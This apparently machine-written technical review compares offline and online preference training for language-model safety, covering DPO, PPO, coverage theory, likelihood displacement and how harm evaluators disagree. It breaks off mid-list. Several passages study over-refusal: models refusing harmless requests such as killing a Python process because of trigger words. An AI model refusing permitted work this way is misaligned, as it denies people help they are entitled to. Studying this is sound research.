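# Offline and online preference alignment: how on-policy sampling and retrieval affect the safety of language models

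## What offline, online and on-policy training mean, and how safety is measured

Preference alignment trains a language model on comparisons between answers. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. A person or another model marks one of two answers to the same request as better, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. Developers use this method to get models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Offline alignment uses only comparisons collected before training starts, while in online alignment the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge compares them.

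*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse requests needlessly. It uses the contrast between "How do I kill a Python process?", which a programmer might ask about a hung program, and "How do I kill a person?" A good model answers the first question and refuses the second. A model that has only learned that "kill" is a dangerous word refuses both, and a model with no safety training may well answer both. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues suspect that needless refusals mostly come from oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

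### From demonstrations to preferences

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its early InstructGPT models this way, with about 13,000 prompts in the fine-tuning step.

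Demonstrations are slow to write and don't include examples of bad answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. The next step is therefore to collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For the question about killing a person, the chosen answer would be a refusal and the rejected one a set of instructions. For the Python question, the instructions would be chosen and the refusal rejected. If refusals were always chosen, nothing in the dataset would train the model to keep answering programmers' questions.

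Many recipes use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single score. Training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the share of labellers expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores: 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the gap is one point, and 88% if it is two. The trained reward model can score answers no labeller has read, so online training doesn't require paying people to label every new answer. But those scores can be wrong when the language model starts to write answers unlike the ones in the labelled pairs.

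Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt. They usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference model and discourage the policy from drifting far from it, as measured by KL divergence. To estimate the divergence, they sample answers from the policy, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the reference model responds to a borderline prompt with the same refusal half the time and the same piece of advice the other half. If the trained policy always gives that refusal, the refusal is twice as probable as before, and the divergence on this prompt is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

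Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for limiting the policy's drift. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and a policy that maximizes reward without a limit tends to collapse into a few high-scoring replies. KL divergence, which measures this drift, is also used to compare methods. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare how much each method improves the policy for the same amount of drift.

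### Offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. In the original method, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt and people label which one they prefer. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues note that, in practice, people would rather reuse a public dataset than collect their own. Because another model wrote the answers in such a dataset, they suggest first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers to bring it closer to the data. In both cases, the pairs stay fixed during training. If the policy starts producing a new kind of harmful answer partway through, such as a polite disclaimer followed by a dangerous recipe, and no pair contains an answer like it, the data does not directly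 penalise it.

Iterative DPO repeats the process in rounds. The latest model writes new answers, a judge labels them, DPO runs on the new pairs, and the resulting model writes the answers for the next round. The model that writes the answers can be synchronised with the model being trained more or less often. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary the number of training updates between synchronisations. Training is fully online if the models synchronise after every update, and it is ordinary offline DPO if they never do. They call settings in between, such as 5, 10 or 100 updates, semi-online.

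Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method and works on single answers, with no need for pairs at this stage. It runs as a loop:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for drift from the reference model.
3. An update makes answers with better-than-expected scores more probable and the others less so.
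4. After one or a few updates the policy writes a new batch.

By the last update on a batch, the policy is a few steps ahead of the version that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to limit how far a stale answer can move the model. PPO is complicated to run because it typically needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a fourth network that predicts future reward, and it must generate text throughout training. A popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the fourth network and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

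### Three questions behind the word "online"

People use "online" to refer to who wrote the answers, when the model sampled them, and whether the judge evaluates any new ones, although these can vary independently between training runs.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, reserve the term "on-policy" for pairs in which both answers come from the current version of the model being trained. Self-generated data can be off-policy under this definition. If a model generates a batch of answers and then trains on them, the batch is on-policy for the first update and off-policy afterwards, because that update changes the model's weights.

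Training is offline if the data are fixed and online if new data keep arriving. Whether it is on-policy or off-policy depends on whether the answers come from the current version of the model being trained. Online training is usually on-policy, and offline training is usually off-policy, but there are exceptions. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* describes a set-up in which one process generates new answers while another trains on earlier ones. This training is online because new data arrive throughout, but off-policy because the answers always come from a slightly outdated version of the model. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines the terms in the same way.

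In a typical PPO run, the reward model scores new answers throughout training, but it was itself trained only once, on pairs that an older model wrote. Tang and colleagues stress that online and offline methods can therefore rest on the same human judgments, in which case any advantage of the online method needs an explanation other than more human information. As the policy improves, the reward model may also become poorly calibrated on answers better than any it was trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes a remedy in which people label the new answers and retrain the reward model, a procedure also called "online RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used "online" in that sense for models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week on fresh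 human comparisons. Guo and colleagues skip the reward model and ask a large language model to compare each new pair directly.

Other papers call a method "online" if it needs no training and "offline" if it changes the weights. Halloran (2025) uses the terms this way in *MCP Safety Training*, a paper on attacks against tool-using models, and so counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as offline. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps that convention. PPO is offline under this definition, although most researchers treat it as the standard example of online training. "Inference-time alignment" is a clearer name for methods that change a model's behaviour while it answers but don't change its weights.

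| Case | Who wrote the answers | When | Does a judge see new answers? | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Mostly other models | Before training | No | Offline, off-policy |
| One-off self-generated batch | The target model before this training | Once, before training | Only that once | Offline; off-policy after the first update |
| Iterative DPO | The latest model | Before each round | Yes, every round | Online in rounds; drifts off-policy within a round |
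| PPO | The current policy, or one a few updates old | Throughout training | Yes, every batch | Online and on-policy, or nearly so |
| Inference-time alignment | The finished model | When a user asks | Only if the method includes a judge | Neither, since no weights change |

Training on a fixed batch of the model's own responses is offline, though it is the method readers most easily mistake for online training. *OffSeeker* (2026), a recipe for training web research agents, is an example. The fine-tuned model writes several attempts at each task, and a strong language model scores them. Each of the two best attempts is paired with each of the two worst, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in all. DPO then trains the same model on these pairs. The run is offline because nobody samples or scores anything once DPO has begun.

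### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes what a model reads and leaves what it has learned as it was. It has four steps:

1. The user's request becomes a query, sometimes after rewording.
2. A retriever searches a collection of texts for passages related to the query.
3. The system puts the top few documents into the model's context together with the request.
4. The model writes its answer with those documents in view.

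The retriever may be a web search engine, a sparse retriever that matches words, or a dense retriever that compares meanings. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), a test for reward models, includes all three. A dense retriever turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It then returns the texts closest to the query, ranked only by relatedness. Unless someone adds a filter, no step checks whether a document is harmful or whether the request should be answered.

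RAG is usually used to reduce errors by supplying rare or recent facts. The collection can also hold other material, such as worked examples of requests to accept or refuse. None of the four steps retrains the model, so any effect on its refusals has to come from the added text.

### Refusals, attack success and helpfulness

A refusal is an answer in which the model expresses unwillingness to fulfil a request, which is different from not knowing the answer. Röttger and colleagues sort answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. They count an answer that only offers a safer alternative as a full refusal. A partial refusal mixes refusal and compliance, such as a lecture on how killing time is unsafe followed by tips for passing time at an airport. Over-refusal, which they call "exaggerated safety", is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful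 one.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, according to a stated judge. The "attack" can be an elaborate text designed to get round a model's training, or just the plain question. Halloran notes that the developers of Llama 3 reported both a violation rate, which is the share of harmful prompts the model does not refuse, and a false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. The violation rate counts a rambling non-answer as a failure, which an ASR may not do, depending on the judge.

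A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Halloran therefore draws ten answers per prompt and distinguishes the mean refusal rate from a strict rate, which counts a prompt as refused only if all ten answers refuse. If a model refuses each prompt 90% of the time, independently at each try, its mean refusal rate will be about 90% but its strict rate only about 35%. The strict rate is closer to what an attacker would encounter by retrying the same prompt.

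Most helpfulness scores come from comparing models' answers. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Elo scores convert many such comparisons into a single scale, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard sets of instructions with a language model as judge. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval offers a length-controlled win rate. They are also sensitive to which answer comes first, so Guo and colleagues average over both orders. Even then, Gemini Pro, the judge in their final evaluation, agreed with human preferences only about 70% of the time. A model can also score highly on general instructions while refusing many harmless requests, if the instructions rarely resemble harmful ones.

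### What the judges of harm miss

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators of the kinds researchers commonly use. Each evaluator judged the same 1,040 answers, which came from two Llama models under one automated attack. By the paper's own labels, the attack success rate was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. One person did the labelling, so the labels are only a reference point, but the spread among the evaluators does not depend on them.

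Keyword matching counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", and as compliance otherwise. It therefore cannot distinguish a harmful answer from a useless one. If a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, the matcher counts it as a successful attack. Keyword matching can also label a compliant answer as a refusal. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, their matcher counted the reply as a refusal because it opened with condolences that began "I'm sorry".

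Safety classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe according to a fixed list of harms, so they miss harms that are not on the list. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed were requests for misinformation. The tool scored the answer without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Classifiers also vary widely in how much they catch. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) checked several against their own labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the unsafe exchanges and wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones, while the OpenAI tool of the time caught 5% and wrongly flagged almost none.

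A model judge is a general language model with written instructions for rating answers. It can take context into account. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the evaluator that came closest to the human labels was a model judge with explicit criteria and a yes-or-no verdict. Results depend heavily on the instructions and the cutoff. With one set of scores from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more as a successful attack gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. Judges can also miss partial refusals. In the XSTest study, human annotators found them in 21.6% of one model's answers to safe prompts, while GPT-4 as judge found them in 5.6%. GPT-4 also declined to classify 11 answers from another model, apparently because they were too unsafe to discuss.

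Evaluators disagree partly because they define harm differently. One checks whether the model did what the request asked, and another checks whether the output could hurt anyone. Instructions for a weapon that would never work count as harmful only under the first definition. Wan and colleagues counted such instructions as successes but required fake news to be plausible, which is a defensible judgment call. A gap of three or four points between papers with different judges may therefore not reflect a real difference in safety. Large gaps are more trustworthy, since all eight evaluators scored a much stronger attack at least 58 points above the weaker one.

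### A model that refuses everything

A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt would have an ASR of zero on any set of harmful requests, so it would top every ranking that reports ASR alone. It would also refuse every harmless request. A program that complies with every prompt would never over-refuse, but it would comply with every harmful request too.

A model's attack success rate (ASR) can fall without the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses 70% of requests at random has an ASR of 30% and an over-refusal rate of 70%, if every compliance with a harmful prompt counts as harmful. If it refuses 90% at random instead, its ASR falls to 10%, which looks like a large gain in safety. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless look-alikes from the refusal rate on harmful prompts reveals the problem. The difference is zero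 for any model that refuses at random and 100 percentage points for a perfect model. Both rates still need reporting, because the two errors are not equally serious. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal acceptable if it makes a model significantly safer.

### The recurring datasets

SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two of the most frequently mentioned datasets, are used mainly for training, though researchers also test models on prompts held out from them.

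- SafeRLHF, in full PKU-SafeRLHF, has 44,600 prompts with answers from Llama-family models, and Ji and colleagues labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that one answer can win on the first and lose on the second.
- HH-RLHF is the data of Bai and colleagues, about 160,000 samples by the count of *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026); crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in one part and the more harmful answer in the other, so in the second part the answer they passed over is the one that safety training should favour.
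- AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful behaviours and the set that the papers reviewed by Wan and colleagues reuse most, although many entries repeat one another.
- HarmBench has 510 distinct behaviours, against 58 in AdvBench by the count in *HarmBench* (2024), and it covers plain requests, requests that come with a context, and requests for copyrighted text.
- XSTest sets 250 safe questions against 200 unsafe ones with similar wording; all are short, single-turn and in English, so failing it reveals a definite weakness while passing it proves rather little.

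## What the mathematics says about learning from fixed preference pairs

DPO and PPO start from the same goal, which is to raise the reward of the model's answers while limiting its drift from the reference model. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The best policy is the one that maximises

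the average of r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), over answers y drawn from π.

The average log ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. PPO estimates the whole objective from fresh samples, while DPO rearranges the problem so that training doesn't need them.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

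The goal has an exact solution, which was known before DPO. It multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this solution into the goal gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The policy does not affect β log Z, and the divergence is at its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 points multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e², about 7.4.

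Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues remove it in three steps:

1. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z.
2. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels.
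3. Replace the unknown π\* with the policy in training, and adjust the policy to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

For a pair with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the result is

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − β log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a gap into a probability. The quantity β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) plays the part of the reward, so Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. Each update pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round. In their experiments a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

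### A lower loss with fewer refusals

The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. It falls if the chosen answer becomes more probable, but it also falls if both answers become less probable and the rejected one drops faster. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with a particular refusal 20% of the time, a particular harmful answer 20% of the time, and something else the rest of the time. The dataset holds one pair, with the refusal chosen and the harmful answer rejected. The table gives two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

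| | Reference | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (chosen) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful answer (rejected) | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Everything else | 0.6 | 0.899 | 0.596 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

In result A, the refusal's probability has halved, which gives a log-ratio of −0.693. The harmful answer's probability has fallen by a factor of 200, which gives a log-ratio of −5.298. The difference is 4.605. Multiplying it by β gives 0.4605, and the loss is 0.489. Result B has the same loss because the refusal is again 100 times as probable as the harmful answer, but the model gives the refusal four times as often as in result A.

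Result A makes the model safer than before if "everything else" consists of other polite refusals, and more dangerous if it consists of harmful answers in different words. The loss is 0.489 in both cases. The implicit reward of everything else has risen to about +0.04 while that of the refusal has fallen to −0.07, although no preference label covers that comparison.

In an online run, a model in state A would produce one of these other answers about nine times in ten, and the reward model would score it. This scoring matters more here than the penalty for drift, because the KL divergence of result A from the reference is about 0.29, so the penalty is only 0.03 reward points at β = 0.1.

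### When training on refusals makes a model comply

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

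The simplest experiments use a single prompt, in which the model has to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

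Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more probable because of how the model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and has another list for each word in its vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of the two lists, and a higher score makes the word more probable. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list. Suppose these lists have just two entries, one for negativity and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is (−0.2, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, of "No" by −0.2 and of "Yes" by +0.2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains because the subtraction cancels most of the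 negativity the other two words share and leaves a small step away from it.

For longer answers, the similarity between the two answers' hidden states also matters. Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score to measure it. They add up the hidden states along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits between the two answers, a measure proposed earlier, did not predict the losses.

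They then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The pairs preferred refusals to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. On the training prompts, DPO instead cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Since the dataset contained no harmless prompts and gave no reward for helpfulness, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

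The pairs in this experiment were self-generated, so self-generated data are not enough to prevent this failure. The models already refused most of the prompts, and for more than 70% of them both answers were refusals. DPO therefore mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, much as it had lowered "Never" relative to "No". Razin and colleagues found the same damage when they trained only on pairs of two compliant answers.

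Training on human-labeled answers from a range of other models caused no drop in the refusal rate. The labels and the contrast within pairs also differed, so this result doesn't show that other models' text is safer. Filtering is a cleaner test because the answers still come from the same model. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of self-generated pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

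Iterative DPO would include some of the compliant answers that emerged during training in the next round's pairs, often alongside a refusal. The first batch had few pairs that contrasted a compliant answer with a refusal.

A good learner should sometimes lower the probability of the chosen answers. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) built an artificial problem with 100 answers, the best of which never appeared in the training pairs. The answers shared features, so a preference between two of them carried information about the others. Both DPO and an online method lowered the probability of the chosen answers and raised that of the unseen best one. In a version without shared features, DPO raised the total probability of the unseen answers, with no information about whether they were good.

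### What fixed pairs leave undecided

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, state the problem of unseen answers as a theorem. For a fixed preference dataset, they compare two sets of policies. The first contains every policy obtained by fitting a reward model to the data and then optimising it perfectly with PPO. The second contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same data. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the first set is a proper subset of the second, so DPO can reach every PPO solution and some that PPO cannot.

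The first half of the proof follows from the derivation of DPO. A best-fitting reward model has a matching best policy, and inserting that policy into the DPO loss gives the same minimum. Any flaw in a reward model that PPO could exploit therefore also has a counterpart among the DPO solutions. The second half is an example with three answers and one preference pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second.

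| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In an example with three possible answers, the preference data ranks the first above the second, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero and the first does not, however much probability goes to the third. By contrast, PPO's solution gives the third answer zero probability, because it multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor.

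This example works only if the reference model gives the third answer a probability of exactly zero, and real language models give every possible answer some probability. Suppose the reference gives the third answer one chance in a million. No pair contains that answer, so the reward model's score for it is a guess. If the guess is two points above the first answer's score and β is 0.1, the exponential multiplies the third answer's odds relative to the first by about 485 million, and the ideal PPO policy gives the third answer more than 99% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, with no exact zeros, every policy that gives all answers some probability is the best policy for some reward function. So the theorem separates the methods only if something restrains the reward model. It also covers only which policies minimise a loss, not which of them training will find.

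Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect requires a probability of exactly zero. Their small experiment had eight prompts and eight possible answers, with small neural networks as the policy and the reward model, and a preference dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO still raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The effect therefore does not depend on exact zeros, though a toy problem gives little idea of its size in a language model. To study language models, Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, where PPO again did better than DPO.

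### Coverage: how well the data match the policy

Song and colleagues object that the three-answer example rests on a badly fitted reward and on a preference so certain that only an infinite reward gap could produce it. They give a stronger example, in which the implicit reward is almost right on everything the reference model writes. The reference model writes answers A and B but never C. If the implicit rewards of A and B are each 0.01 too low and β = 0.1, each answer has about 90% of the probability it should have, and the missing tenth must go to C. The reward gap between A and B is still exactly right, so no preference between them can reveal the error.

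This example also gives C a reference probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the policy infinitely bad by the original goal. But here a similar problem arises even without the zero. If the reference model produces C once in a million answers, the divergence is finite and the fit on the reference model's answers hardly changes, yet the policy still produces C almost one time in ten, which is a serious failure if C is a working recipe for a poison.

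These examples all depend on coverage, which is how well the source of the data represents the answers that a policy gives. Song and colleagues measure it by the largest value of π(y) / π₀(y), the probability of an answer under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. If the policy gives an answer one time in ten and the reference gives it one time in a million, the ratio is 100,000, and an error that was negligible in the data can matter 100,000 times as much when the policy is used.

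Global coverage puts a ceiling on this ratio for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same bizarre answer, so the reference must give every answer at least some minimum probability. Local coverage requires a ceiling only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee, while online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the ceiling times the root-mean-square error of the reward on the reference's answers.

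The difference comes from which answers each method uses to measure drift. PPO measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, so the penalty increases if the policy starts to write C. DPO compares the policy with the reference only on answers in the dataset. With bounded scores, the divergence of the ideal PPO policy cannot exceed twice the largest score divided by β.

However, the guarantee for online training is loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20. A policy within that limit can give an answer half the time even if the reference policy gives it less than once in 10¹⁷ tries. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially, so they assume a reasonably small local ceiling instead of deriving one.

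Song and colleagues also tested whether checking drift on fresh samples helps without labelling them. Their hybrid method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on new answers. On a summarisation task that did not involve harmful requests, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It still fell short of published PPO results, and they suggest that the separate reward model may generalise better than their theory assumes.

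### How fresh samples improve coverage

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a property of the reference model. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study how coverage changes over the rounds of iterative DPO. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is in a region around the ideal policy where coverage is better throughout. The next batch then contains more of the answers that matter, so the next update has a smaller error, and this repeats in later rounds.

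The comparison is between an on-policy learner and one that gets a single batch from the starting model, the one-off self-generated case. Let C be the coverage ceiling, ε the acceptable error, and R a limit on how far the ideal policy lies from the start. In the worst case, the one-batch learner needs a number of pairs proportional to C/ε², while the on-policy learner needs about R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and R = 4, that is 100,000 pairs against about 3,700. These figures leave out constants and factors for the number of features, some of which are large, so only the trend is meaningful. Halving the error quadruples the number of pairs the one-batch learner needs, but adds only C log 2 to the on-policy learner's coverage term, C log(R/ε).

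The proof makes several assumptions:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy changes the starting model only through a weighted sum of fixed features of each answer, and some choice of weights gives exactly the ideal policy. A neural network learns its features as well.
- The ideal policy's answers vary along every feature, so that comparisons between them can reveal every weight.
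- The coverage ceiling grows in a regular way with distance from the ideal policy, which Kim and colleagues consider a mild condition.
- The labeller follows the true preference probabilities. If it doesn't, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences.

For safety training, the weak points are the first batch and the labeller. Every batch must still be about as large as C, so if the starting model almost never writes a certain kind of harmful answer, sampling from it will almost never produce one for the labeller to judge. A labeller that misses a category of harm will miss it in every round.

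If another model wrote the fixed answers, its coverage replaces the starting model's and could be better, so the result does not favour fresh samples over all fixed data. Kim and colleagues construct a fixed source of answers, spread out to be as informative as possible about every feature. An equal mix of these answers and on-policy samples gives convergence in two rounds, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on C.

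In their experiments on general chat, on-policy DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, compared with 41.3% for DPO on a fixed batch after three passes. They did not measure refusals or harmful answers.

### The case for a better offline loss

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the trouble with learning from fixed preference pairs comes from the DPO loss and similar losses, and that a different loss might do better on the same data. They prove that none of these losses can improve a model on prompts it handles badly without making it worse on prompts it already handles perfectly.

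Suppose people prefer one of two acceptable answers 60% of the time, and the reference model already gives that answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. A sensible method would leave the model unchanged. With β = 0.1, the best policy under DPO gives the preferred answer almost 99% of the time, because DPO treats the 60–40 preference as a reward and adds it to the reference model's existing lean towards that answer. PPO with a perfect reward model has the same best policy because both methods optimise the same objective, so sampling fresh answers would not help here.

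Hu and colleagues also point out that when each pair has only one label, as in many public datasets, the chosen answer appears to win every time. The DPO loss is then lowest when the rejected answer has probability zero. This holds for any β and any reference model, so at its minimum the loss no longer keeps the policy near the reference. In practice, early stopping and other limits on training prevent the policy from going that far.

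Their replacement, EXPO, comes in two versions, one of which uses the sum of two terms as its loss. The first term fits the policy's own odds between two answers to people's preferences, so a 60–40 preference should produce a 60–40 split. The second takes unlabelled answers from the reference model and penalises the policy for making them less probable. Neither term requires sampling from the policy. In the earlier example, results A and B had the same DPO loss. The first EXPO term is also equal for both, but the second is 1.91 for A and 1.60 for B, so EXPO favours B, which has more refusals. Hu and colleagues prove that both versions can keep good behaviour on some prompts while improving it on others, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and training reaches the minimum.

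The experiments are less decisive than the proofs. With Llama-3-8B, EXPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 16.7% for DPO, but the ordinary win rates were both 14.6%. EXPO also beat DPO on HH-RLHF, but GPT-4o judged helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the result doesn't show whether refusals improved. EXPO was compared only with other offline methods. Hu and colleagues claim only that a better loss might narrow the gap between offline and online training, since most evidence for online training comes from comparisons with DPO and similar losses. They add that offline training is simpler and cheaper, and that a better loss could also be used in iterative training.

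EXPO does not solve the problem of answers that nobody has judged. If the policy moves a tenth of its probability from the reference model's usual answers to one that the reference almost never gives, EXPO's second term rises by about 0.1, whether the new answer is a kinder refusal or instructions for a weapon.

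## Experiments that compare fixed pairs with freshly sampled answers

A proof that fixed pairs can leave a model's behaviour undecided doesn't show how much this matters in a real training run. One way to measure this is to train one copy of a model on fixed pairs and another on fresh answers, then compare them. Most such comparisons are hard to interpret because other things change as well. For example, PPO and DPO have different losses, and only PPO has a reward model.

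### The same loss with different samples

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed one of these differences by using the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), for both kinds of training. IPO uses the same gap between log-ratios as DPO, but it moves the gap multiplied by β towards one half, whereas DPO keeps increasing the gap. The offline version takes both answers from a fixed dataset, while the online version samples both from the current policy and uses a preference model to pick the winner.

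Both versions also had the same information about which answers are good. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, trained on the original human labels, served as the ground truth and relabelled every fixed pair. The offline runs trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used those pairs to train a much smaller preference model, which then judged the fresh answers. At the end, the golden model compared each policy's answers with those of a strong fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

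A single final score would depend on when training stopped, so Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies overfitted to an imperfect training signal. At the same divergence, online training generally did better, and its best win rate was higher on all four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training had the higher peaks even though the offline runs were tuned over learning rates, β and training lengths, while the online runs used one setting.

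The gap in best win rate was smaller for harmlessness and general chat than for the other tasks. Harmlessness also took fewer training steps to learn. One possible reason is that refusals resemble one another, so a fixed dataset can cover good answers to harmful requests more easily than good summaries, but the experiment doesn't test this. The win rate on harmlessness prompts also doesn't measure how often a policy refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

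Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap:

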